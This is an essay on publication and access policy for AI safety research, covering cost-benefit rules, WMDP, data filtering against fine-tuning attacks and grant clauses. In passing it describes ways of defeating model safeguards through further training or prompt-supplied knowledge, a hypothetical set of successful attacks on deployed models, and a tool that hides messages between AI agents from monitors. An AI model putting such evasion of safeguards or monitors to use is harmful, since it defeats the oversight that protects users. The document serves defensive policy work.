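Researchers have to be able to repeat an experiment before they can confirm or refute it. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, by Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour in a model. A third study found that both were partly right but had used methods too inconsistent to compare. Publication made the third study possible, but somebody still had to do the work. A funder who cares about replication should pay for it directly. If a result is sensitive, a dozen vetted teams could replicate it without releasing it to everyone.

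Openness also lets people outside the companies improve a tool. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo and Lawrence Chan started a long debate about this with their post *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*. One reply quotes an argument that interpretability tools will improve the way cars and programming libraries did, through thousands of small changes by users. On this view, a tool that only a small group uses will stay bad. But most people in machine learning don't work on safety, so many of a popular tool's users will want to make models more capable. An academic in Melbourne replied that his colleagues will publish something either way, and that interpretability is better than what they would otherwise work on.

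Mistakes tend to get corrected sooner when they are public. In computer security, researchers who find a flaw usually warn the software's maker and then publish. The maker can often write a repair within weeks and send it to users automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe accept this argument for publishing software flaws but doubt that it carries over to AI. They cite criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, which no software update can fix. Faster correction is therefore a strong reason to publish errors in safety methods, but a weaker reason to publish ways of attacking people.

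Outsiders can't hold a laboratory to account for research they don't know about. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) expects openness about safety measures and goals to be beneficial, and wants outsiders to be able to supervise a project's plans. But such openness rarely requires a company to release its weights or code, and auditors can provide much of it even if parts of their reports stay confidential.

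Bostrom thinks a philanthropic funder would plausibly speed up progress more by supporting open science, at least in theoretical work and improved methods. That is a good reason to publish findings that mainly help safety, but it may be a reason not to publish findings that speed up AI in general.

### The case for restriction

A dual-use result helps both attackers and defenders, so one has to ask who gains more. Shevlane and Dafoe consider whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they could apply it. On the defenders' side, they consider whether a remedy exists, how many people would work on it and how hard it would be to put in place. The design of a uranium centrifuge, for example, helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help its neighbour build a better shelter. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would make misuse worse in a significant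 fraction of AI cases. They deliberately leave out other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress, so their conclusion covers only its effect on misuse.

Kapoor and colleagues, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), object that critics of open models often ignore what people can already do. They focus on marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release adds to that from closed models and older technology such as web search. For several kinds of misuse they found only weak evidence of any. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises their method in six steps:

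1. Specify the threat.
2. Examine the risk that exists without open models.
3. Examine the existing defences.
4. Give evidence of the risk that releasing the weights would add.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The method is sound, but the findings are from early 2024, and Kapoor and colleagues expected the risk to change as models and defences improved. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also warns of a "boiling frog" scenario, in which each release is only slightly riskier than the last but the total risk becomes unacceptable. It therefore calls for companies or regulators to set a limit on tolerable risk first. Shevlane and Dafoe reject a similar excuse for publishing, that another group would soon publish the same result. They think researchers should instead choose the policy they would want the whole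 field to follow.

Restriction may also slow a dangerous race. Suppose a developer has a working system but needs six more months to make it safe. With a year's lead, it can take that time. If everyone shares the same algorithms, its lead may be only a month, and a less careful rival could overtake it. This is Bostrom's main worry about open development. He also sees a benefit in closer competition, which makes it less likely that one small group will control the technology. And he expects slightly more openness to have only a modest effect on the speed of progress, so the risk of a race is a weak reason to withhold a typical safety paper.

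Some information, such as details that would help someone make a disease spread more easily, is dangerous whatever the author intended. Keeping it secret works only until somebody else discovers it, which a well-funded government might do quickly. But Shevlane and Dafoe point out that many potential attackers have far fewer resources, and secrecy can still stop them.

If test questions are online, developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident, and scores then rise even if the models are no better at what the test is meant to measure. But outsiders can't find the faults in a private test. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on a public four-choice test of biology knowledge, compared with 25% for random guessing. If the test had been private, a developer might have kept treating such scores as a measure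 of knowledge.

### Does safety research speed up capabilities?

The argument about racing assumes that safety research helps people build more capable models. There are anecdotes on both sides but few measurements.

The best-known case is H3, or "Hungry Hungry Hippos", a language model design that some safety researchers saw as a product of published interpretability work. Their concern helped prompt Hobbhahn and Chan's post. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* wrote that other papers had also credited interpretability, but knew of none that had contributed to the most capable models.

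By contrast, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford website, says that close study of attention has led to many fundamental improvements. Attention is the mechanism language models use to relate words to one another. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because the essay's definition of interpretability includes informal analysis by people trying to improve a model.

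The lack of clear examples may also mean that interpretability isn't very good yet. One participant in the debate about publishing wants to understand a game-playing network well enough to rewrite it by hand. He expects that a tool that could do this would greatly help people build stronger systems, but he thinks today's tools help little with either capabilities or safety. If he is right, the lack of harm so far is weak evidence that future breakthroughs will be harmless.

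Another participant guessed that norms about publishing could change the speed of capability progress by about 10%. Over five years, that would bring capabilities forward by about six months. According to the argument about cars and programming libraries, that speedup is worth accepting for a world where everyone can easily look inside their models. So even people who agreed on the size of the effect could disagree about whether to publish.

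*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) provides the most systematic data, comparing dozens of chat models' scores on common safety benchmarks with their general capabilities and the computing used to train them. Many of the safety scores correlated highly with both. If the correlation with general capability were 0.9, differences in capability would account for 81% of the variation in safety scores (0.9² = 0.81). A developer could then probably get a higher safety score just by training a larger model.

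This is a useful warning for funders who pay for better scores, but it doesn't show that safety research speeds up capabilities, because larger models may do better on both safety and capability tests. A low correlation between the two doesn't prove that a safety benchmark is good either, since a test that produced random scores would also have a low correlation. To find out whether a safety method works, a funder could compare models of equal general capability, some trained with the method and some without it.

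Overall, the evidence supports publishing ordinary interpretability work. In the rare case that a finding shows how to train much more efficient models, researchers could show it to a few trusted colleagues first, because one such paper might matter more than a hundred harmless ones.

### A rule for deciding

Openness is the better choice when

extra benefit of openness > added probability of misuse × harm from misuse

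Both sides compare openness with the best alternative, which here is managed access.

Suppose 500 people would use a tool if it were public and 40 would use it under managed access, and each user gains one unit of benefit. Open publication then adds 460 units of benefit. If serious misuse would cause 100,000 units of harm, the added benefit equals the added expected harm when publication raises the probability of misuse by 460 ÷ 100,000 = 0.0046, or 0.46 percentage points. For example, if the probability under managed access is 1%, publication is worthwhile as long as the probability under open access is below 1.46%.

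The answer depends heavily on the estimate of harm:

| Harm from misuse | Highest acceptable rise in probability |
|---:|---:|
| 10,000 units | 4.6 points |
| 100,000 units | 0.46 points |
| 1,000,000 units | 0.046 points |

When the harm is uncertain, one should use the average figure rather than the most likely one. Suppose misuse has a 90% chance of causing 10,000 units of harm and a 10% chance of causing 1,000,000. The average is 109,000 units, which gives a limit of 0.42 points, compared with 4.6 using the most likely figure. The unlikely case accounts for more than 90% of the expected harm.

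Even the average can mislead if misuse is more probable in the case where it does more damage. This could easily happen, because a more powerful tool attracts more people who want to misuse it. Suppose openness adds 0.1 points to the probability in the mild case and 1 point in the severe case, an average of 0.19 points. Multiplying this by the average harm gives 207 units, well below the benefit of 460. But working through the two cases separately gives a different answer:

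0.9 × 0.001 × 10,000 + 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 1,009 units

On these figures, publishing would be a mistake.

Waiting may be better still. Suppose that six months of testing under managed access would show which case is true, and that the tool stays useful for five years. The delay loses a tenth of the extra benefit, leaving 414 units. In the mild case, the researchers publish and gain 404 units after subtracting 10 for expected misuse. In the severe case, they keep the restrictions. The mild case has a probability of 0.9, so the expected gain from waiting is about 364 units, whereas publishing immediately has an expected loss of 549. Real testing would be less conclusive, which would reduce the gain from waiting, but the researchers could still either publish or keep the restrictions afterwards.

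The rule applies to one release at a time. If 100 releases each add 0.4 percentage points to the probability of a separate disaster with a loss of 100,000 units, all of them pass, because the expected loss from each is 400, which is less than 460. Yet if the risks are independent, there is a 33% chance of at least one disaster. A government might reasonably refuse to accept that chance, which is why the *International AI Safety Report* calls for a limit on total risk.

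Nobody can estimate the probability of misuse to a tenth of a percentage point, but the rule is still useful because it shows how wrong the estimate would have to be to change the decision. The error needed is small for some outputs and enormous for others.

### An interpretability library

Suppose a library for studying models' activations would have 2,000 users if it were public and 100 in a closed network. If each user gains one unit of benefit and serious misuse would cause 100,000 units of harm, publication is worthwhile unless it raises the probability of serious misuse by more than 1.9 percentage points.

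The library should be open. Someone with the skill to alter an open-weight model through it could probably do so with PyTorch, so publishing the library seems unlikely to add much risk. Public users also find faults and add support for new models, which a closed group would have to do itself.

Some tools built with the library are exceptions. A detector that companies could train their models to evade may be more useful under managed access. During the debate about publishing, one participant asked what to do with a tool that could explain an entire network. A strong supporter of openness called that case unclear, partly because a main reason for publishing is to speed up interpretability research, and such a tool would leave little of that research to do.

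### The WMDP benchmark

The biology test in which the longest answer was so often correct is part of a larger benchmark called WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) describes 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which cost over $200,000 to develop. Much of the money came from the $190,000 regrant that Dan Hendrycks made through Manifund in January 2024. Hendrycks was also a senior author of the paper. He evidently understood the project well, but he had a conflict of interest because he was funding work he would co-author.

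Before WMDP, companies and governments mostly kept such tests private, and outside researchers had no shared way to measure whether they had removed dangerous knowledge from a model. Li and colleagues wanted a public test that wouldn't teach anyone to build a weapon, so they sorted knowledge into three levels:

- general science, which a safe model should keep
- knowledge related to dangerous work, such as a step that comes before it, which the questions test
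- directly dangerous information, which they left out.

At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. The team also removed sensitive material and anything covered by export controls. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

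Publishing the questions looks right under the rule, because many researchers use them and they add little to what an attacker could already find. Publication also let O'Brien and colleagues discover the problem with long answers and replace the biology test with two stricter versions, of 868 and 1,076 questions.

A related collection of 24,453 biology documents is more sensitive, because someone could use it to teach a model the knowledge its developer had removed, so researchers have to apply for access. Publishing the questions openly while restricting the documents is sensible, since far more people benefit from the questions than need the documents.

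Li and colleagues suggest a similar division for models. A company would give approved users, such as virologists, the full version and ordinary users a version without the dangerous knowledge. They also recommend screening all orders for synthetic DNA. Donors could help pay for that kind of defence, which reduces the possible harm from many different releases.

### A model trained on filtered data

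A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads the weights can often undo this with further training. EleutherAI says in *Deep Ignorance*, its blog post about the study by O'Brien and colleagues, that such safeguards are plausible only when people use the model through an interface that the developer monitors. The study tested removing dangerous subjects from the training data instead, so that the model would never learn them.

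The researchers, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two suspicious terms from a list. In the full version, a small language model then classified the flagged documents as ones to keep or remove. This filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. A stricter version skipped the second check and removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage and 9% in the last.

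The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. On the stricter biology test that hides the list of answers, they scored no better than chance. The researchers compared filtering with "circuit breaking", which trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of dangerous subjects:

| What happens to the model | Filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on unrelated text | Still works | Soon fails |
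| Further training on relevant biology | Mostly works, up to 300 million tokens | Fails much sooner |
| The user supplies the information in the prompt | Fails | Works |
| Further training, with the information supplied | Fails | Fails |

Filtering withstood more than ten times as much further training as the best earlier safeguards. Using both methods together protected the models against more kinds of attack than either did alone. However, the combined attack in the last row defeated every defence the team tried. The models were small, weaker than others of their size, and not trained as chatbots. The study tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions and did not test the ability to carry out a project.

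The researchers published the models and code but withheld a dataset of filtered training data, apparently the documents they had removed. This fits the rule because the models contained less knowledge than existing open ones, so releasing them added almost no risk, and other researchers can use them to study how missing knowledge differs from suppressed knowledge. A collection of the removed documents would have saved an attacker a lot of work.

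Whether a company could safely release a much more capable filtered model is a separate question. The University of Oxford (2025) quoted the co-author Stephen Casper as saying that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts", which goes further than the results. In autumn 2026 the lead author, O'Brien (2026), worried in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that the paper had painted "a too rosy picture" and said that filtering alone isn't enough for open-weight models. In 2025 he had thought that a model that needed the information in its prompt would add little for an attacker who could already search for it. He no longer finds that convincing, having seen how much AI agents speed up his own work even though he already knows how to code.

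People who replied to O'Brien disagreed. One asked which companies were treating filtering as a complete solution, and another had become more optimistic about filtering. A third cited Moonshot, a Chinese developer that said it had filtered training data for a new Kimi model, but considered the results weak. An older objection on the same page is that a capable enough model could work out the missing knowledge from general science. The study's models were too weak to test this.

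The date of the decision matters. Suppose, for illustration, that opening a capable model adds 20,000 units of benefit and misuse would do 10 million units of harm. Release is then worthwhile only if it raises the probability of misuse by less than 0.2 percentage points. If the rise is 0.3 points without filtering and 0.15 with it, only the filtered model is worth releasing. But if better agents double the added risk to 0.3 points a year later, the filtered model also exceeds the limit, and nobody can recall the copies.

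A developer should estimate how dangerous a model could become over the years people will use it. Thinking Machines Lab lists this as a subject for its grants and asks how quickly safeguards weaken as an attacker puts in more time, data or effort. Until there are better answers, managed access is the safer choice for a model whose full version could give serious help with a biological attack.

### A private test set

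The main drawback of publishing a private test is that it stops working. The rule still applies, but the difference is mostly in the benefit of publication.

Suppose a test gives each user one unit of benefit a year, and has 500 users if it is public or 40 under managed access. If the public version stops being useful after six months because developers start training on it, it provides 250 units in total. The restricted version would need more than six years to match that, so restricting access is hard to justify by the number of users alone.

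But some users matter much more than others. Suppose five of them are auditors who use the test to judge whether companies should release a model, and each auditor's use is worth 50 units a year. The public test now provides about 373 units in total before it stops working, while the private test provides 285 a year. Managed access is better if the private test lasts more than about 16 months.

The questions in a test of whether a model deceives its users should probably be kept private, because a model that had seen them could pass falsely and a company could rely on the result. The test's owners can limit the harm from secrecy by publishing the method and a few sample questions, and by letting an outside expert check the rest for mistakes. They should also disclose who paid for the test and who has seen it, since contributors to FrontierMath weren't given this information in full. The double-blind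 method that Google DeepMind and AVERI tried would let auditors use the questions without showing them to the developer. Once the owners have replaced the old questions, they can publish them so that other researchers can check the earlier scores.

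## Writing publication and access rules into a grant

Funders and grantees can settle most questions about release in the grant agreement, before anyone knows whether the results will be dangerous or embarrassing. Once the results exist, each side has an interest in a particular answer. Under the MacArthur Foundation's *Intellectual Property Policy* (2008), the foundation agrees terms case by case when it makes the grant.

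### What funders' terms require

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit, has the simplest rule. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP*, for applications due by 31 October 2026, requires grantees to open-source the code, data and other outputs that the grant funds. The RFP states no exception for dangerous results. The rule seems to be new, because the conditions in Foresight's *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025) didn't include it.

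Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, sets more detailed conditions in a 2026 joint call for research on interacting AI agents, listed in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Google Funding Conditions*. Grantees must release code under the Apache 2.0 licence within three months of creating it, and most other work under the CC BY 4.0 licence. Both licences let anyone reuse the work, even commercially, if they give credit. Grantees can't apply for patents, and they must make their data freely available, subject only to privacy law. Because the deadline for code runs from its creation, a dangerous tool could be due for release before anybody had reviewed it.

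Applicants can decline Google.org's money and still compete for awards from the call's other funders, which include Schmidt Sciences and ARIA, a British government research agency. Each funder may add its own limits to the final award, according to Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. A team that might produce sensitive data should probably decline Google.org's conditions.

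British government programmes leave more room for exceptions. Recipients of the *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), an earlier programme of what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), owned their intellectual property. They had to make "every reasonable effort" to share what they learned with the public, and to release any software under an open-source licence. UK Research and Innovation, which helped run the programme, could agree to different terms in writing.

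The Alignment Project sets publishing restrictions case by case, depending on the type of project and which coalition member funds it, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). Recipients own their intellectual property, but the Project gets a free, worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. For a sensitive dataset, the agreement should therefore specify whether this licence covers restricted material.

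Applicants need to raise publication and access terms early, because the AI Security Institute's standard agreement isn't negotiable. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gave successful applicants one week to sign it. The best time to raise them was during the four weeks when shortlisted teams developed their proposals with a research sponsor. The guidance also says reviewers consider how a team will share its findings, so a team planning to restrict a dataset should explain who could still use it. The Alignment Project is now closed to applications, but its website says the institute expects to run other academic grant programmes.

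In *Scaling Trust* (2026), ARIA says it would like everything from its programme on trustworthy AI agents to be open if releasing it is "ethically responsible", without saying who decides that. ARIA also charges a small royalty when a grantee licenses ARIA-funded intellectual property to an organisation outside the UK. Since an open licence covers users everywhere, grantees should get written confirmation that the royalty doesn't apply to a free release.

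Schmidt Sciences appears to have no public rule on whether or when grantees must publish. Its *Professional Ethics & Code of Conduct Policy* (2026) lists open sharing of knowledge as an aim but doesn't require grantees to release anything. It usually leaves intellectual property with the recipient, under the recipient institution's own policies, so a university could patent a result that the researchers wanted to give away.

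The lack of a rule may be partly due to the form of the award. Schmidt Sciences' *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains that the funder prefers gifts, which need only a simple letter, to grants, whose agreements include terms on intellectual property. A funder that wants to enforce a publication rule has to put it in the gift letter or sign a full agreement.

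### Openness about the grant itself

A funder can require open results and still keep the grant private, as Foresight does when a grantee asks it not to list a project publicly. A funder can also announce a grant and never release the work it paid for.

In the AI Safety Fund's latest announcement, the Frontier Model Forum named the recipients and their projects but not the size of each grant, so readers can't tell whether most of the money went to biosecurity or to AI agents. Coefficient's database gives individual amounts but, as described earlier, leaves out some of its largest grants. Applicants to either funder should ask for its terms on publication and intellectual property before accepting money.

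Some funders have also withheld or removed information about their recommenders and donors. Two of the twelve people who recommended the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 grants are anonymous. When Lightcone Commons launched, it listed a tentative amount for each donor to its first round, including two anonymous donors. Manifund reports that by 1 November the Lightcone Commons website named six donors, listed amounts for only two and no longer mentioned the anonymous ones.

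Manifund's own platform is much more open, because applicants post their proposals publicly and anyone can see what they receive. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants there, and its account shows 45 grants worth $4.52 million from the start of 2025 to 1 November 2026. That is about 11% of the $40 million that Manifund estimates the fund gave in those two years, and most of the rest has no public breakdown.

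Public proposals let outsiders point out a flaw or a conflict of interest before the funder awards any money. They can also reveal an unpublished idea to competitors, or a security project's methods to the people it is meant to stop. An applicant can reduce both risks by publishing the aim and budget and sending the method privately to the funder.

Donors may also want privacy to avoid a flood of requests, and anonymous evaluators may be franker about a friend's project. But applicants can't spot a conflict of interest if they don't know who judged them. ARIA's *Basic Research Grant Funding Letter* (2024), a model agreement, offers a reasonable compromise. ARIA promises to treat the results it sees as the grantee's confidential information, but it may publish a summary of the agreement with confidential details removed.

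A philanthropic funder could publish each grant's recipient, amount, dates and one-sentence purpose within 60 days of signing. If it had to keep some grants confidential, it could still publish their number and combined value each year, such as "three security grants, $2.4 million". Outsiders would then know how much was missing from the list.

### Eight clauses

A funder could adapt the following clauses, taking a lawyer's advice on the final wording. The time limits are suggestions.

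1. "The grantee will publish each paper, dataset and piece of software within 90 days of finishing it, under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, unless clause 2 applies." This prevents useful work from staying on a laptop after the researchers move on. It also covers projects that fail.

2. "The grantee will send the reviewer any output that contains serious help with building a weapon, a working attack on an AI system in use, questions for a private test, or a way to make training powerful models much cheaper." A closed list stops the funder from calling anything it dislikes sensitive. Outputs that aren't on the list go straight to publication.

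3. "The reviewer is [name], with [name] as substitute. Neither works for or receives money from the funder, the grantee or an affected company, apart from a fixed fee for reviewing." The funder then can't judge a result that embarrasses it, and the project doesn't stop if the reviewer falls ill.

4. "The reviewer will decide within 30 days, and may stop the clock once, for up to 15 days, to ask questions. If the reviewer misses the deadline, the grantee may publish everything except the listed material, which goes into managed access." This prevents delay from becoming an unofficial refusal. It also avoids releasing a working attack just because someone was slow.

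5. "The grantee will tell a company about a fault in its product 60 days before publishing details. The company may correct facts but may not block publication." The company gets time to protect its users, but it can't keep the fault secret by promising a repair that never comes.

6. "The grantee or the funder may appeal within seven days to three named people, who will decide within 14 days." An appeal protects both sides from one reviewer's mistake.

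7. "Managed access ends three years after it opens, and the material becomes public, unless a new reviewer gives written reasons for renewing it. Each renewal lasts at most one year. The funder pays for managed access while it lasts." Without an end date, material can stay secret because nobody remembers to check whether it is still dangerous.

8. "Nobody may stop, delay or change a publication because its findings are unfavourable to the funder, the grantee or a company, or reduce later funding for that reason." This prevents open censorship as well as quieter pressure through renewals.

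The last part of clause 8 matters most when a funder pays year by year. Schmidt funds large projects as a series of one-year awards and doesn't guarantee the next one. Its code of conduct also tells grantees not to do anything that could reasonably bring Schmidt into disrepute. The rule is probably aimed at misconduct, but a cautious researcher could worry that it covers publishing an embarrassing result. The award letter should say that publishing honest findings never breaks the rule.

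Other foundations have tested parts of this approach outside AI safety. The Moore Foundation's *Data Sharing and Intellectual Property Policy* allows limited or delayed release to protect the legitimate interests of grantees, researchers or the people studied. GiveWell's *Open Access Policy* requires a grantee that restricts data for legal or ethical reasons to justify the restriction, and to warn GiveWell in advance if it expects problems. It is sensible to make whoever wants secrecy justify it, but clause 3 gives the decision to an outsider because the funder may also have something to hide.

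The clauses must bind every institution that works on the project. Schmidt prefers to pay one lead institution, which passes money to its partners. If the lead signs the clauses but leaves them out of its contracts with partners, a partner could publish the sensitive data or refuse to release the rest.

### Running managed access

Managed access needs staff, money and an organisation that will still exist after the project ends. Thinking Machines Lab runs a light version for model access, giving researchers up to six months of access and support, with scheduled check-ins, in addition to the credits described earlier. Its *Safety Research Grants* lists four criteria for choosing proposals: relevance, feasibility, whether a test measures what it is meant to, and how easily others could reproduce and use the method.

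Those criteria are for judging the research. Someone who controls dangerous data also has to judge the applicant, so the scheme below covers both. Its figures are illustrative.

A custodian, such as a university data archive, checks each applicant's identity and employer, and a scientist with no stake in the project judges the applicant's purpose. The applicant's institution also signs the access agreement, so it shares responsibility for any breach. The team that made the dataset can advise but shouldn't decide who gets access, because it might refuse a rival who wants to check its work.

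Approved users analyse the data on the custodian's servers. They may take away statistics and short examples that the custodian has checked, but not the records themselves. They agree not to share their accounts or use the data to train a model for release. Access lasts a year, after which they must explain why they still need it.

The servers record who opened which records and when. A user who normally reads 50 records a day and suddenly opens 2,000 triggers an alert, and a staff member asks why. The logs can reveal what a researcher is working on, so only the custodian's security staff should see them.

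Suppose the scheme receives 40 applications a year and approves 25:

| Yearly cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---:|
| Vetting | 40 applications × 3 hours × $100 | $12,000 |
| Checking logs and alerts | 100 hours × $100 | $10,000 |
| Helping users | 80 hours × $100 | $8,000 |
| Servers and storage | Fixed price | $12,000 |
| Outside security test | Fixed price | $8,000 |
| **Total** | | **$50,000** |

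This comes to $2,000 for each approved group. If ten datasets shared the servers and the security test, the cost per dataset would fall to about $32,000 a year. Funders with several sensitive projects should therefore share the cost of one custodian.

The grant agreement has to specify who takes over as custodian when the money ends. A university is a risky choice if the arrangement depends on one researcher staying. The Alignment Project, for example, ends its agreement if the applicant moves to another university. Grantees also can't always save money for later, because ARIA's model agreement doesn't let them keep unspent funds and the Alignment Project normally pays in arrears. The simplest solution is a separate contract in which the funder pays the custodian in advance and names a second custodian in case the first one closes.

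### A $1 million grant from start to finish

Suppose a university team asks for $1 million over two years to test whether the safeguards on AI models withstand determined attackers. The team will produce a software library for running the tests, a paper, and a dataset of attempted attacks. Some of the attacks will probably work on models that people are using.

| Budget item | Amount |
|---|---:|
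| Salaries | $560,000 |
| Computing | $110,000 |
| Preparing the code for release | $30,000 |
| Reviewer and appeal panel | $20,000 |
| Managed access for three years | $150,000 |
| Travel, publication and accounting | $30,000 |
| University overhead, at Schmidt's 10% limit | $100,000 |
| **Total** | **$1,000,000** |

Managed access takes 15% of the grant, which is a lot for a dataset that perhaps 25 groups will use. The funder should ask at this stage whether the team needs to keep the successful attacks at all. Here it does, because other researchers can't check the results or test new safeguards without them. The funder and the team then agree a rule for each output:

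| Output | Rule | Expected release |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Open, with no attacks included | Month 6, then regular updates |
| Paper | Open after review and notice to companies | Month 18 |
| Dataset | Managed access | Month 18, and public from month 54 unless a reviewer renews the restriction |

The team publishes the library in month 6. Three months later a user finds that it counts some refusals as successful attacks, and the team corrects the error before its main experiment.

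By month 16 the team has tried 6,000 attacks on models from four companies, and 900 have worked. It sends the draft paper and the dataset to the reviewer and notifies the companies on the same day. The reviewer replies after 25 days that the paper may report every result and explain the method but must leave out the wording of the 900 successful attacks. The reviewer puts the whole dataset into managed access, because the failed attacks include near misses that an attacker could improve.

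Three of the companies start repairs. The fourth, whose model did worst, asks the team to remove its name, which clause 8 rules out. The company also points out that the paper gives the wrong version number for its model, and the team corrects it. The paper comes out in month 18, after the 60 days' notice, and managed access opens at the same time.

The grant ends in month 24, but managed access continues for another 30 months. The custodian already has the money for those months, which is $125,000 of the $150,000 for managed access. When the lead researcher changes jobs in month 30, users can keep working because the data and logs were never on her university's computers.

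In month 54 a new reviewer asks the custodian to have the 900 attacks tested again. Since 700 no longer work on any model still in use, the custodian publishes them, along with the failed attempts that can no longer help an attacker. The other 200 still work on open-weight models, and the developers can't repair the copies people have downloaded. The reviewer restricts those 200 attacks and the remaining failed attempts for another year, and the funder pays the custodian a further $50,000.

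### When the rules fail

Suppose the same agreement had only required the team to get the funder's approval before publishing "potentially harmful" results. The team sends its paper in month 16, and the programme officer looks for an expert. The expert asks for another experiment in month 19. The programme officer leaves in month 21, and the replacement wants a fresh opinion. When the grant ends in month 24, nobody has refused permission, so the team has no decision to challenge. The paper's main author has taken another job, and the companies' customers still don't know that the safeguards fail.

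Under the eight clauses, the longest review would take 66 days: 30 for the decision, 15 for questions, 7 to file an appeal and 14 to decide it. The 60 days' notice to companies runs at the same time. A hard case may need longer, but the team could publish its main findings while the dangerous details stayed in managed access.

A promise of openness can fail too. Suppose a team accepts Google.org's conditions and builds a tool that detects secret messages between AI agents. In month 10, the team finds that a modified version of the tool can write messages that evade every monitor it has tested. The team has promised to release code within three months of writing it, and the published conditions contain no exception for safety. Releasing the code on time would give attackers the tool before anyone has improved the monitors, but withholding it would break the agreement.

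The best remedy at that point is a written waiver from the funder, with an outside expert checking that the danger is real. Without that check, any team could avoid publishing weak work by calling it dangerous. If the original agreement had included a safety exception, the team would not have had to negotiate one before the deadline.

Even with a waiver or an exception, the team cannot recall what it published in the first nine months. If a skilled attacker could rebuild the dangerous version from that code within a week, withholding the rest would achieve little, and the team should immediately warn the makers of the monitors and help them write a defence. If rebuilding it would take a year, the team should withhold the new code and use the time to test a repair with the makers.
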